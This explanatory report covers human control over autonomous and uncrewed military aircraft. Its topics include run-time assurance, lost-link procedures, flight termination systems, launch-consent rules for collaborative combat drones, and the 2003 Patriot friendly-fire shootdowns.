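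The combination has worked in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and a run-time assurance system steered it clear by choosing the safe command closest to the network's own, instead of blending in a backup. The model used flight-test data and was more detailed than the one in Guardrails. Guardrails leaves avoiding other aircraft for future work, so the system as flown would not have prevented a collision in a dogfight.

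The Air Force Test Center's HAVE HOLIDAYS tests in 2026 may since have combined an agent with enforced limits in flight.

### What ground-collision avoidance has already shown

Automatic systems have overridden fighter pilots in ordinary service for years. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student pilot over Arizona in 2016, compares the F-16's predicted path with the terrain below and pulls up when it predicts a crash. Singletary and colleagues note that flying into the ground was the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, partly because hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction.

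Air & Space Forces Magazine says the system "has saved a number of lives" but gives no figure for pilots or aircraft. Even a few such cases are stronger evidence than the X-62A tests in one respect, because the emergencies were unplanned and the ground was real.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Auto GCAS is therefore a precedent for the monitor rather than for the agent being monitored. The paper describes this kind of monitoring as the most likely near-term way to certify neural-network controllers, because nobody can yet prove enough about the networks themselves.

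A large part of designing Auto GCAS was keeping it from acting when the pilot did not need it. Pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up, which engineers call a nuisance trip, could spoil an attack or expose the jet to enemy fire. Pilots who experience too many nuisance trips may stop trusting the system or switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a human pilot would already have pulled up.

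Waiting longer to act leaves less room for error. For a jet descending at 300 feet per second, one extra second of safety margin raises the height at which the system has to act by 300 feet, from 1,470 to 1,770 feet in the pull-up example. A larger margin protects better against a bad model or a slow sensor, but it also interrupts more flights that would have ended safely.

An AI agent could make this compromise harder. A human pilot who has not pulled up by the usual point is probably in trouble, but an agent may be planning a later, harder recovery that it can complete. A trigger set at that point would then interrupt manoeuvres that were going well. If engineers delay the trigger to suit the agent, the system has less time to act when the agent is wrong.

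Guardrails began to intervene well before the jet reached the floor. When the pilot kept pushing down, control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup, and the jet bounced gently up and down. The team could reduce the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but it chose to leave the pilot more authority. Engineers might give the backup more control if an AI agent were flying with nobody else on board.

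### Safe flying and lawful targets

None of these systems can determine whether an agent should attack. A monitor can enforce a minimum altitude because it can measure altitude and compare it with a limit. It has no comparable measurement for whether an aircraft on radar is a bomber or an airliner, or whether its crew is trying to surrender. An agent could shoot down the wrong aircraft while staying within all of the X-62A's 200 or more limits.

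Software could still restrict weapons in simpler ways, such as blocking shots outside a set area. This might prevent some unlawful attacks, but a person would have to choose the area and know who was inside it. When the 2023 dogfights became public, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that the team had complied with "American norms for safe and ethical use of autonomous technology". The flights support the claim about safety much better than the one about ethics. The agents followed their training rules, but their opponent was a friendly pilot who had agreed to the fight, and they fired no real weapons.

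## Override with nobody on board

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to take over when something goes wrong. The radio link, the stored plan for losing that link, and the attempt to bring the aircraft down can each fail, sometimes on the same flight.

### Three runaways

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched a Hellcat, a Second World War fighter converted into a pilotless target, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast for missile tests over the Pacific. The drone did not respond to radio commands and turned towards Los Angeles, according to *The Battle of Palmdale* by The X-Hunters, two people who look for old crash sites. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* reports that either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver may have failed.

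The Navy called for help, and two Scorpion interceptors chased the Hellcat drone. They fired all 208 of their unguided rockets and missed every time. The rockets started brush fires, sent fragments through houses in Palmdale and damaged a car with two people in it. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel, then cut through some power lines and crashed in the desert, doing far less damage than the attempt to stop it.

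On 13 September 2009, controllers lost "positive control" of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan. Controllers tried repeatedly to regain control before the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter as a last resort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which drew on a New York Times report about leaked documents. The F-15E hit the Reaper with a missile, and the drone crashed into a remote mountainside.

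The Air Force would not speculate about the cause. The Reaper's course suggests that something besides the link had failed, because no sensible plan for a lost link would send an armed aircraft across a border. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) also reports that the Reaper had not followed its safety procedures.

The Navy did find the fault in a runaway Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter made by Northrop Grumman. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight. A program should then have brought it straight back to the airfield to land, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted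 Airspace* puts it about 40 miles from the city. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it at a nearby Navy airfield.

This rescue suggests that the link had failed on the ground, since the helicopter could still receive commands. In 1956, a spare transmitter would have helped only if the fault had also been on the ground.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly for the helicopter's failure to turn back. According to The Register, a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine, and cancelled the routine. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of two events. Such faults are hard to find by testing. If one lost link in a hundred happened at the wrong moment, a team that simulated fifty lost links would have a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault.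 FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by the time of the incident. The Navy restricted the fleet's flights and changed the software.

### What happens when the link fails

Drones routinely lose the link to their operators. The Register reports that they normally circle until contact returns, which almost always happens soon. Designers plan a series of steps for a lost link, though the details vary between aircraft.

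The software first has to establish that the link is gone, so it starts a timer when valid signals stop and resets it if they return. With a short timeout, the aircraft may break off its mission whenever its own wing blocks the antenna in a turn. But during a long timeout it keeps following its last command, and at 400 knots it covers more than three nautical miles in 30 seconds.

The aircraft may then climb, because the curve of the Earth blocks radio signals that travel in straight lines. The maximum range to an antenna near the ground is roughly

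1.23√h

nautical miles, where h is the aircraft's height in feet. Climbing from 1,000 to 10,000 feet therefore extends the range from about 39 to 123 nautical miles. This helps much less if the link runs through a satellite. The aircraft may also circle at a set point, which gives the operators time to restart their equipment or change stations, as long as it keeps enough fuel to get home.

If contact does not return, the aircraft follows a stored route back. The route has to avoid mountains, towns and other traffic. Operators have to update it during the mission, because a straight line home that was safe an hour ago may now lead into a ridge.

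An aircraft that can land itself does so at the end of the route. Others circle near the base until a crew there makes contact by short-range radio. If the crew can't make contact, the aircraft should fly to a chosen place and ditch before it runs out of fuel.

The sequence works only if the aircraft can still fly, but a lost link may be the first sign of a crash. In 2011, a Predator drone lost its satellite link over Afghanistan after a lightning strike, according to a U.S. Air Force accident report. A few later bursts of data showed it falling rapidly and out of control. Investigators presumed that it crashed before completing its emergency return.

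Other cases remain unexplained. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost contact that May and did not return to base. Investigators had not found the crash site when they reported four months later. Investigators also did not find the wreckage of another Predator, which lost its link in September 2017. The U.S. Air Force report on that loss concludes that the crew could not restore the link "for unknown reasons". Without the wreckage or more data, nobody can tell whether the return plan failed or never had a chance to take effect.

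### The same plan under jamming

Returning to base when the operator's signal is lost is usually a safe default in peacetime, but in a war it gives the enemy an easy way to end a mission. They can jam the signal without having to break a code or hit the aircraft.

A jammer is often closer to the aircraft than the operator's transmitter is, so it needs less power to produce an equally strong signal there. The power an aircraft receives from a transmitter falls with the square of the distance. With identical antennas, a 10-watt jammer 10 miles away is as strong at the aircraft as a 1,000-watt transmitter 100 miles away. Designers can make jamming harder, but not impossible, by using antennas that receive mainly from the direction of the operator or a satellite, and signals that hop between frequencies.

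The peacetime steps can also expose the aircraft. Climbing makes it visible to more radars, and circling at a fixed point makes it an easy target. Flying straight home helps the enemy find the base. If one jammer cuts off a whole formation, all its aircraft may head for the same point at once.

The enemy may jam satellite navigation as well. The aircraft then has to work out its position from its own measured accelerations, and even a good system drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour. After two hours, the aircraft can probably still find the right region, but not a runway.

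The opposite default is to continue the mission. This makes jamming less useful, but nobody can call the aircraft back if the target has moved or a ceasefire has begun. The risk is small for a reconnaissance drone taking photographs, but an armed drone may kill people after the reason for the attack has gone. One compromise is to let the aircraft continue for a limited time inside a set area, with its weapons locked, and then return to base.

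Planners have to choose before take-off what the aircraft will do if it loses contact, without knowing whether an enemy or a broken transmitter will be the cause. The aircraft may not be able to distinguish between the two causes.

### Ending a flight on purpose

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets the rules for flight termination on US test ranges. It covers rockets as well as uncrewed aircraft. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* shows that Sweden's Esrange Space Center also applies the standard, with minor changes.

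The system needs a receiver to pick up the safety officer's command. In a common older type, each command is a combination of radio tones. Tones A and C together arm the system. The safety officer then replaces C with B, and A and B together end the flight. The receiver must not produce a terminate command unless an arm command came first, so a single stray signal should not bring the aircraft down.

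The system also has to work when the rest of the aircraft fails, so its main power source must be independent of the aircraft's other systems. If it has two redundant chains of components, each needs its own power. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the Council accepts one independent chain plus a terminate command sent over the normal control link. The independent chain has priority, and the normal link must not be able to override it.

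Termination cannot be reversed. It stops the engine and leaves the aircraft unable to glide. Otherwise, an aircraft that glides ten feet forward for every foot it drops could travel nearly 38 miles from 20,000 feet, far outside the area the range has cleared of people. Explosives can destroy a rocket, but the Council suggests that for an aircraft it may be better to move the control surfaces so that it loses control. A helicopter must also be unable to autorotate, which means using the air flowing up through the rotor to slow its descent. A parachute is optional.

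Automatic triggers are for cases in which a command cannot get through. A fail-safe can end the flight when the termination system's power drops too low or its radio signal disappears for too long. An aircraft without an autopilot has to become unstable if it loses its control link, so that it comes down inside the cleared area. Under these rules, a converted fighter used as a target, as the Hellcat was in 1956, needs at least one independent means of termination if it has an autopilot.

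Another kind of trigger compares the aircraft's position with set limits and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses them. It needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, because one false position could make it destroy a healthy aircraft. Run-time assurance also acts at a limit, but it tries to save the aircraft.

Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the action. An aircraft at 400 knots flies about 170 feet in that time. If a safety officer takes three seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, the aircraft flies another 2,000 feet. Test ranges can plan for this by keeping people well away from the flight path, but in a war the ground below won't have been cleared of people.

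### Why 0.999 is hard to prove

The Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. This means the evidence must show that the system's failure rate is unlikely to exceed one in 1,000 uses. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for flight safety systems on launch vehicles.

Suppose engineers tried to prove this by testing alone. As in the calculation for takeovers on the X-62A, the chance of n straight passes, here 0.999ⁿ, has to fall to 5 per cent. They would need

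n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 4,740.

Crashing 3,000 aircraft to test a receiver is impractical, so the Council treats the requirement as met if the system complies with the rest of the standard. The standard includes design rules, tests of components under heat, cold, vibration and shock, and a check of the whole system before flight. Engineers can also send a receiver thousands of commands on a test bench, but those tests may miss a fault that would cause it to fail in flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction based on careful engineering, not a measured success rate.

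Redundancy makes the figure easier to reach, but only if the components fail independently. Take two receivers that each fail 1 per cent of the time, either of which can end the flight. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 1 per cent). Now suppose that a tenth of each receiver's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a lightning strike or the same software error. The chance of losing both becomes

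0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.108%

This is more than ten times as high, and just misses the Council's target of 0.1 per cent. A third identical receiver would barely help, because the shared causes would disable it too. Making the receivers less alike and keeping them apart is more useful. The Council wants redundant components mounted separately, and facing different ways where possible, so that one shock or fire is less likely to disable them all.

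### Missed commands and false alarms

Adding a receiver that can end the flight by itself also creates another way for the flight to end by mistake. Suppose that each receiver misses 1 per cent of real commands and fires wrongly on 0.1 per cent of flights. If these errors are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Arrangement | Misses a real command | Fires by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1% | 0.1% |
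| Two receivers, either can end the flight | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two receivers, both must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |

Under the Council's rules, one working receiver is enough to carry out a termination command, but designers can connect the two fail-safes so that they act only if both receivers detect a problem. In that setup, as long as a receiver detects no fault, it sends the other a signal that blocks automatic termination. Treating commands and fail-safes differently makes sense because a command means that a person has decided to end the flight, while a lost signal in one receiver may only mean that the receiver is broken.

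The Council allows no single fault to prevent termination, but it allows one to cause termination by mistake if this does not endanger anyone and the aircraft's operators formally accept the risk of losing it. That is reasonable on a range, where the loss is mostly money. But a combat aircraft that destroys itself by mistake may fall on the people it was protecting or leave them exposed.

An enemy might also try to trigger the system deliberately. The sequence of arming and terminating tones protects against accidents, but it is not a secret code, so a stronger transmitter that sent the right tones could imitate the safety officer. The Council requires these receivers to reject interfering signals with less than 80 per cent of the real signal's power, but this does not protect against a stronger signal.

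To authenticate commands, engineers can give the ground station and the aircraft the same secret key. The station calculates a number called a tag from the key, the command and a message counter, and sends the tag with the command. The aircraft repeats the calculation and accepts the command only if the tags match. With a 64-bit tag, an enemy without the key has one chance in about 18 billion billion of guessing the correct tag. The counter prevents an enemy from resending a recorded command, because the aircraft rejects any counter value it has already received.

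If a technician loads the wrong key, authentication will make the aircraft reject real commands as well as forged ones. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming. If a fail-safe ends the flight whenever the signal disappears, an enemy can destroy the aircraft with radio noise alone. A fail-safe that protects people near a test range could therefore be a serious weakness in combat.

### Who holds the switch

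On US test ranges, safety staff control the termination system, and the team testing the aircraft may not activate it without their approval. This keeps the decision from people who may have spent years on the aircraft and badly want the flight to succeed. The Council also bans undocumented features and "backdoor" access in the system's software and requires independent checks of that software.

A country that buys a foreign combat aircraft has a similar worry about its supplier. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, some Europeans feared that Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The head of communications at Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour, but he gave no proof. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office said no such switch existed. Belgium's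 chief of defence pointed out that the F-35 is not a remotely controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the claim.

No public evidence shows that the F-35 has a remote kill switch. Outsiders cannot rule one out completely, because they cannot inspect all of the jet's software. But building one would be dangerous for the United States, because if American F-35s shared the design, an enemy who learned to use the switch could disable them too.

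The United States also has less need of one, because most owners depend on it for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. Hensoldt's spokesman himself thought it would be easier to ground the jets by cutting off support for mission planning. Without American support, an F-35 could probably still fly the next morning, but over the following weeks and months fewer jets would be fit to fly, and their data on enemy radars would go out of date. A buyer can assess this risk by reading its support contracts and counting the spare parts in its own stores, without having to find hidden code.

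## Who consents to a shot from an uncrewed wingman

Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force is buying armed drones to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The first two prototype designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Air Force says a person will decide on every shot, but that decision is only one of several steps in firing a missile, and software handles many of the others.

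### Two kinds of software

Each drone runs two kinds of software, which can come from different firms. Flight software handles takeoff, landing and following a set path. Mission software turns a short order from a person into a series of actions, such as flying around a no-fly zone to reach a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), Collins Aerospace supplied the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A. In February 2026, Collins' software controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. The aircraft makers have to get both kinds to work together, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

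The Air Force owns the standard that mission software must follow, so it can move a program from one aircraft to another or change suppliers. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that six firms won places in a six-year pool. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing first, and the Air Force plans to pick one main supplier by summer 2027.

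This division affects where engineers should put the consent lock, which blocks a missile launch until it receives a person's consent. If the lock is part of the mission software, the same software plans the shot and checks for consent, so one bug could defeat the check. Each new supplier's version would also need testing. A separate lock in the weapon controls would work the same way with any supplier's software, much as the X-62A's disengage switch works with any agent. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* explains how the standard lets the service swap software but does not discuss weapons consent.

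Flight software caused the programme's most serious known accident. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10 per cent heavier than calculated needs about 5 per cent more speed to take off. If its centre of gravity is further back than calculated, the nose rises more than it should. The company does not say how large the error was or in which direction. It changed the software, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May.

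No rule about weapons could have prevented this crash. But an armed drone's weight and balance also change when it fires. An AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that both types carry, weighs about 160 kilograms, and the autopilot has to adjust as soon as the drone releases it.

### From prototypes to production

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. In a later exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, Air Force operators, rather than Anduril staff, gave a YFQ-44A its tasks during taxi and flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The operators' equipment included a rugged laptop.

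The Air Force approved both types for production in June 2026, about two months after the crash and four months ahead of schedule. It said then that it could buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* gives a later target of 500 by 2032, and eventually 1,000. An officer in charge of the purchase said the drones had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, which works out to roughly $28 million per drone.

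Weapons tests continued after the production decision. The YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July, and the YFQ-42A fired one from an internal weapons bay in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) describes the internal launch as a first for this kind of drone. Both types were due to fly with other Air Force aircraft in a December exercise, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. General Atomics was already building production aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans advanced.

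### One missile shot

The July shot is the best described of these tests. A YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only in software. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) calls the missile live, but an Air Force spokesperson quoted in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) called it inert. Both descriptions fit a missile with a working motor and no explosive warhead.

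A shot starts with detecting the target. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", a running estimate of an aircraft's position and course. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) says the drone did most of the work of locating the target. But there was no real aircraft to find, so the test cannot show how well the drone's sensors would find one.

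Someone also has to identify the target. The test team had made it up and knew what it was, but in a war identification is often the hardest step. The U.S. Air Force's release on the test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), does not specify who or what will do this in combat. If software or a distant radar crew labels a track "hostile", a pilot who cannot see the aircraft may have little else to go on, and may consent to a shot at the wrong aircraft if the label is wrong.

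Shushnar said that an operator then "tasked the aircraft to engage the target" and that it fired "as instructed". He did not mention a second approval just before launch. That order may have counted as consent, or he may have left out a separate confirmation. New Atlas describes a supervisor on the ground giving the order to fire after the software had locked on, but the Air Force refers only to "a human operator".

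If assigning the drone a target counts as consent, the operator decides early, before the drone has moved into position and perhaps got a better look at the target. If the operator must also confirm the shot, they can use the latest information, but they need a working link when the drone is closest to enemy forces and their jammers.

Once a person consents, the software runs the launch. General Dale White, who oversees the programme for the Pentagon, said that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". He did not list the parameters, which could include the target, an area, a time limit and the number of missiles. The software would then set the exact moment of a launch that a person had already approved.

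The gap between the operator's consent and the software's decision to launch can be long. Suppose an operator consents when the target is 70 kilometres away, and the software waits for a better shot at 50 kilometres. If the two aircraft fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, the drone launches about 33 seconds after consent. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second then takes another 38 seconds to reach the target. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers about 18 kilometres in those 71 seconds, so one could fly into the target area after the operator has checked that it is empty.

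The last step is guidance, when the drone may have to keep sending updates to the missile. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile fired in July was "tracking the target", but declined to elaborate, citing operational security. A digital target reflects no radar waves, so the missile was probably following simulated position data. The shot tested the release and the data links, but probably not the missile's ability to find an aircraft.

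Australia and Turkey have tested that ability. Breaking Defense reports that in December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a "fighter-class target drone" with an AIM-120. Rogoway refers to an earlier test in which Turkey's Kizilelma drone shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. These shots are better evidence than the July one that an uncrewed fighter can complete an attack, but no better as evidence about consent, because whether a missile hits doesn't depend on who authorised it. The teams also knew what they were shooting at, as in California.

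### If the link drops after consent

In the example, the operator had 33 seconds to change their mind before launch. If the link fails ten seconds after consent, nobody can withdraw that consent in the remaining 23 seconds, so the drone needs a rule for what to do.

Under the most cautious rule, the drone cancels the operator's consent when it detects that the link is lost, and the operator has to give it again later. This lets an enemy prevent the shot by jamming the link. And if the drone waits for three seconds of silence before it treats the link as lost, a launch due in that time still goes ahead, even if the operator has just tried to stop it.

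Under a hold rule, the consent remains valid during a break in contact, but the drone does not fire until contact returns. The consent expires if the break lasts longer than a set time, say 15 seconds. In this example, a ten-second break would not delay the shot, because the launch is still 13 seconds away when contact returns. A 15-second break that started five seconds before launch would delay the shot by ten seconds. The two aircraft would then be 6 kilometres closer, and the enemy would have had more time to shoot first.

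After it reconnects, the drone should also wait for a fresh message from the operator before firing. Otherwise it might fire just before a cancellation arrives. A similar coincidence of timing apparently sent the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter towards Washington in 2010.

The third rule lets the drone continue without the link, as long as the conditions the operator approved still hold. This removes most of the benefit of jamming the link. Software can easily check the time and whether the target is still inside an agreed area, but it may struggle to check that the target is still the same aircraft. The operator consented to a shot at a track on a screen. A radar beam 3 degrees wide is about 2.6 kilometres across at 50 kilometres, so two aircraft flying side by side within it can look like one. When they separate, the software may attach the track, and with it the operator's consent, to the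 wrong aircraft.

| What happens | Cancel | Hold for 15 seconds | Continue within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's own wing blocks the antenna for five seconds | No shot until the operator consents again | Shot goes ahead after contact returns | Shot goes ahead |
| An enemy jams the link for a minute | No shot | No shot | Shot goes ahead |
| The target leaves the approved area | No shot | No shot, if the drone or operator checks the area | No shot |
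| The operator learns that the target is friendly | No shot | No shot, if the drone waits for a fresh message | The drone fires at a friendly aircraft |

The rules also differ in what the operator knows. If the link fails just after an operator sends consent, no acknowledgement comes back, so the operator cannot tell whether the drone received the message. The operator can soon assume that no launch is coming under the cancel rule, but under the continue rule a missile may leave at any time until the approved period ends. Giving the same target to a crewed fighter during that period could send its pilot towards a missile.

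A short hold looks like the best default because it tolerates brief losses of the link and still requires a person to be in contact at launch. Continuing without the link is much easier to justify against aircraft that are already attacking, in airspace with no friendly or civilian traffic, than near an airline route. Under any rule, the drone must also reject forged consents and recordings of old ones, just as a flight termination receiver should reject forged or replayed commands.

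In its release on the July test, the U.S. Air Force says the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control "at all times". Taken literally, this rules out a launch after the link has failed, because nobody would then have control. But White's phrase about "pilot-defined parameters", in the same release, would fit the continue rule, and the release does not mention a lost link. Shushnar called the July shot "beyond-line-of-sight". If he meant that the operator was out of sight of the drone, the commands went through a satellite or another relay, which could also fail. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists operation without instructions among the things the Air Force still has to test.

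### One person and several drones

Pilots in F-22 and F-35 fighters are meant to direct these drones to fire at hostile targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First CCA Takes Flight*. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad orders in flight, and the drone's software chose the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) describes an earlier test, also with a single drone, in which an F-22 pilot commanded the company's older MQ-20.

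Air Force officers have disagreed about how quickly pilots should move from controlling one drone to controlling several. In March 2023, General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots should learn to work with one drone before being asked to control more. By January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, thought one fighter could control more drones than the service had expected, and with less sophisticated software, according to the magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. The number of drones is classified. Kunkel based his claim on tests and simulations, but simpler software usually leaves more decisions to the pilot, so the claim is hard to judge without knowing what the pilots had to decide.

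In the early tests, pilots directed drones from a tablet in the cockpit. General Atomics and Lockheed Martin, which build the controls, have both questioned whether this can work in the long run, especially for a busy pilot flying alone, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. If four drones each needed a decision within the same 33 seconds, the Air Force could truthfully say that a human had decided on all four shots, but the pilot would have had about eight seconds for each while also flying a fighter and watching for missiles.

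Moving the decision to someone who is not flying would help. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for directing some missions from command centres, where staff can concentrate on the plan. But a command centre may be hundreds of miles from the fight, which leaves its link to the drone more exposed to jamming than a short link from a nearby fighter.

Research on other kinds of drones gives very different limits on how many one person can manage. Brinkmann, an aerospace journalist, reports that one NASA study suggested more than four aircraft per person "would be problematic". Politowicz, who discussed those tests with him, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do. IEEE Spectrum describes a DARPA-funded study in which one person managed more than 100 ground and air robots and was overloaded only 3 per cent of the time. But most of those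 robots needed nothing from the operator at any given moment, and giving a robot a task is a much smaller decision than approving a missile shot. Three per cent is also nearly two minutes in every hour. In air combat, those two minutes would probably come when several drones had found targets at once and the pilot had to decide whether to let them fire.

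## Whether a human supervisor can step in in time

A pilot who has eight seconds to judge each shot may run out of time, but more time does not always help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of US Army Patriot missile batteries could stop their weapons, and in one case had about a minute to do so. They still shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a van in which the crew watches a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (a human is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human is "on the loop"). Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard,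 a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much busier skies, where a target is more likely to be a friendly aircraft.

Patriot is ground-based, but its crew's job resembles directing armed drones. People in both jobs see symbols on a screen instead of the aircraft themselves, and they depend on software to label those symbols. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* draws the same comparison.

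### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent a radio query asking it to identify itself as friendly, got no reply, and fired. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry.

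The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the jet's crew no warning. The computer treated the lack of an identification reply as one sign that a track was a missile. When the Patriot crew queried the jet, they were therefore repeating a test the computer had already counted, and the result could not show them that the computer was wrong.

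The crew had few other ways to check the aircraft's identity. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Even with those codes, the battery would have received no reply if the fault had cut power to all of the Tornado's identification equipment. Battalion headquarters had better information about the air traffic, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

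The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

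Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives the crew less than ten seconds rather than a minute. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the computer classified it as a threat. If the shorter figure is right, the crew had almost no chance to consult anyone.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. A launcher on standby could not fire, so this worked like a weapons-consent lock.

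On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, according to Hawley. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot, but the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile hit the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

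According to US Central Command's summary of its investigation, as described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered one of them to launch status. Operators in this account mistook the jet for a missile, whereas in Hawley's they may not have known the jet was there.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight. The standby rule had given the director control over the launch, but that control was of little use when he misunderstood what his order would do.

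### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than it deserves. According to Hawley, people with this bias monitor the system poorly and do what it recommends without thinking. The Patriot crews had learned this bias partly from the Army. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, their culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this.

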